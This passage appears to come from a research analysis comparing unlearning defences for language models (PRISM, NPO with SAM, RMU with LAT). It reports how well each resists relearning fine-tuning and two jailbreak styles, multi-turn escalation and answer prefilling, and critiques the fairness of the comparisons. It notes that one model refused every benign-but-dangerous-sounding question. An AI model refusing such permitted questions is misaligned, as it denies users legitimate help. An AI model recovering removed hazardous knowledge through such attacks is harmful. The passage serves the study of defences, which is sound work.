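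None of this carried over to the news articles in MUSE. After 100 steps of relearning, PRISM's verbatim recall was 56.0, close to the original model's 58.3 and slightly worse than the 53.3 for NPO with SAM. On facts, PRISM scored 52.9 and NPO with SAM scored 55.9. The paper calls PRISM the most robust choice on this dataset, but bases that judgement on a combined score measured before any attack. Changing the weight of the probe penalty didn't help, since verbatim recall after the attack stayed between 54 and 59 at every setting.

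PRISM resisted prompt attacks slightly better than NPO with SAM. On Llama-2-7B, conversations that build up to a harmful request succeeded 19.6% of the time against PRISM and 24.1% against NPO with SAM. Attacks that write the first 15 tokens of the model's answer succeeded 29.3% and 32.5% of the time. But the PRISM model's MMLU accuracy was 26.2%, close to guessing, compared with 41.8% for the original model. It also refused every question in a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model with so little remaining ability and such broad refusals would resist many prompts even if it had not unlearned the harmful knowledge.

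On the newer Ministral-8B, PRISM preserved more general knowledge than NPO with SAM, scoring 38.5% on MMLU compared with 23.8%. The original model scored 64.0%. But PRISM removed less of the biology knowledge, and its model still answered 32.3% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25.4% for NPO with SAM. PRISM's advantage against the two prompt attacks was again small, at 7.8% versus 8.5% for the conversations and 17.5% versus 20.0% for the 15-token answers.

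### Direct comparisons under fine-tuning

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* also tests SAM and LAT against the same relearning attack. The next table shows recall of the Harry Potter books after 100 steps, when the attacker had 100 or 200 forget examples.

| | Retained knowledge before attack | VerbMem, 100 / 200 examples | KnowMem, 100 / 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
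| NPO with retain loss | 30.3 | 17.5 / 18.5 | 32.3 / 36.4 |
| NPO with SAM | 32.8 | 17.4 / 16.6 | 33.6 / 33.1 |
| RMU | 14.9 | 97.0 / 91.0 | 53.2 / 50.0 |
| RMU with LAT | 46.4 | 98.4 / 82.2 | 47.5 / 45.1 |
| PRISM | 49.6 | 13.3 / 13.1 | 37.5 / 24.4 |

With LAT, nearly all of the text came back and the facts returned to about their original level, while the model with SAM kept most of the text forgotten. But NPO with an ordinary retain loss did almost as well as NPO with SAM. The gap between the SAM and LAT models therefore comes mainly from the difference between NPO and RMU, so this isn't a fair comparison of weight and activation perturbation.

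It is fairer to compare each defence with its own base method. SAM changed NPO's scores by at most about 3 points, sometimes for the worse. LAT lowered RMU's factual recall by about 5 points, but only from above the original model's level to roughly that level, so it gave no protection. LAT raised verbatim recall at one attack size and lowered it at the other. Neither defence shows a clear benefit here, though LAT left the RMU model much more useful before the attack.

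The RMU-LAT baseline may also be weaker than Sheshadri and colleagues' method. The loss in the paper adds the attacker's change $\delta$ to the same activations $h$ that RMU compares with its target $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Since

$$\|h + \delta - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2 = \|h - (c\,\mathbf{u} - \delta)\|_2^2$$

an update with $\delta$ held fixed just moves the target slightly. Sheshadri and colleagues add the change *before* the target layer, so that layer has to send the activations to the target even when its input has shifted. If the baseline followed the printed formula, it trained very little robustness.

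The base loss matters a great deal, and whether NPO or RMU resists relearning better can depend on the kind of attack. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* measured how much forgotten performance each method recovered under different kinds of fine-tuning, where lower recovery is better.

| Fine-tuning data | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Forget data | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics | 0.60 | 0.32 |
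| Sentence-pair reasoning | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Film reviews | 0.53 | 0.36 |

RMU looks far better than NPO when the attacker uses unrelated data and somewhat worse when the attacker uses forget data. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, RMU lost more of its forgetting than NPO did. Comparing SAM on NPO with LAT on RMU therefore mixes the effects of at least three things: the perturbation, the forget loss and the attacker's data.

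The two approaches slow training by similar amounts. In the PRISM experiments, LAT added 28% to the time of an RMU step, while SAM added 35% to the time of an NPO step with a retain loss.

Xiao and colleagues come closer to a matched test by adding SAM and minor-component unlearning to the same base losses. But minor-component unlearning only selects which activation directions are used for forgetting and doesn't perturb the activations, so its more consistent gains are weak evidence about LAT.

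The comparison of SAM with RepNoise in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* doesn't settle the question either, because RepNoise trains the model's activations on harmful text to resemble Gaussian noise rather than adding noise to them during training. Separating the effects of weight and activation perturbation would require training RMU with SAM and RMU with LAT until they matched in both forgetting and general ability, then running the held-out relearning test on both for several hundred steps.
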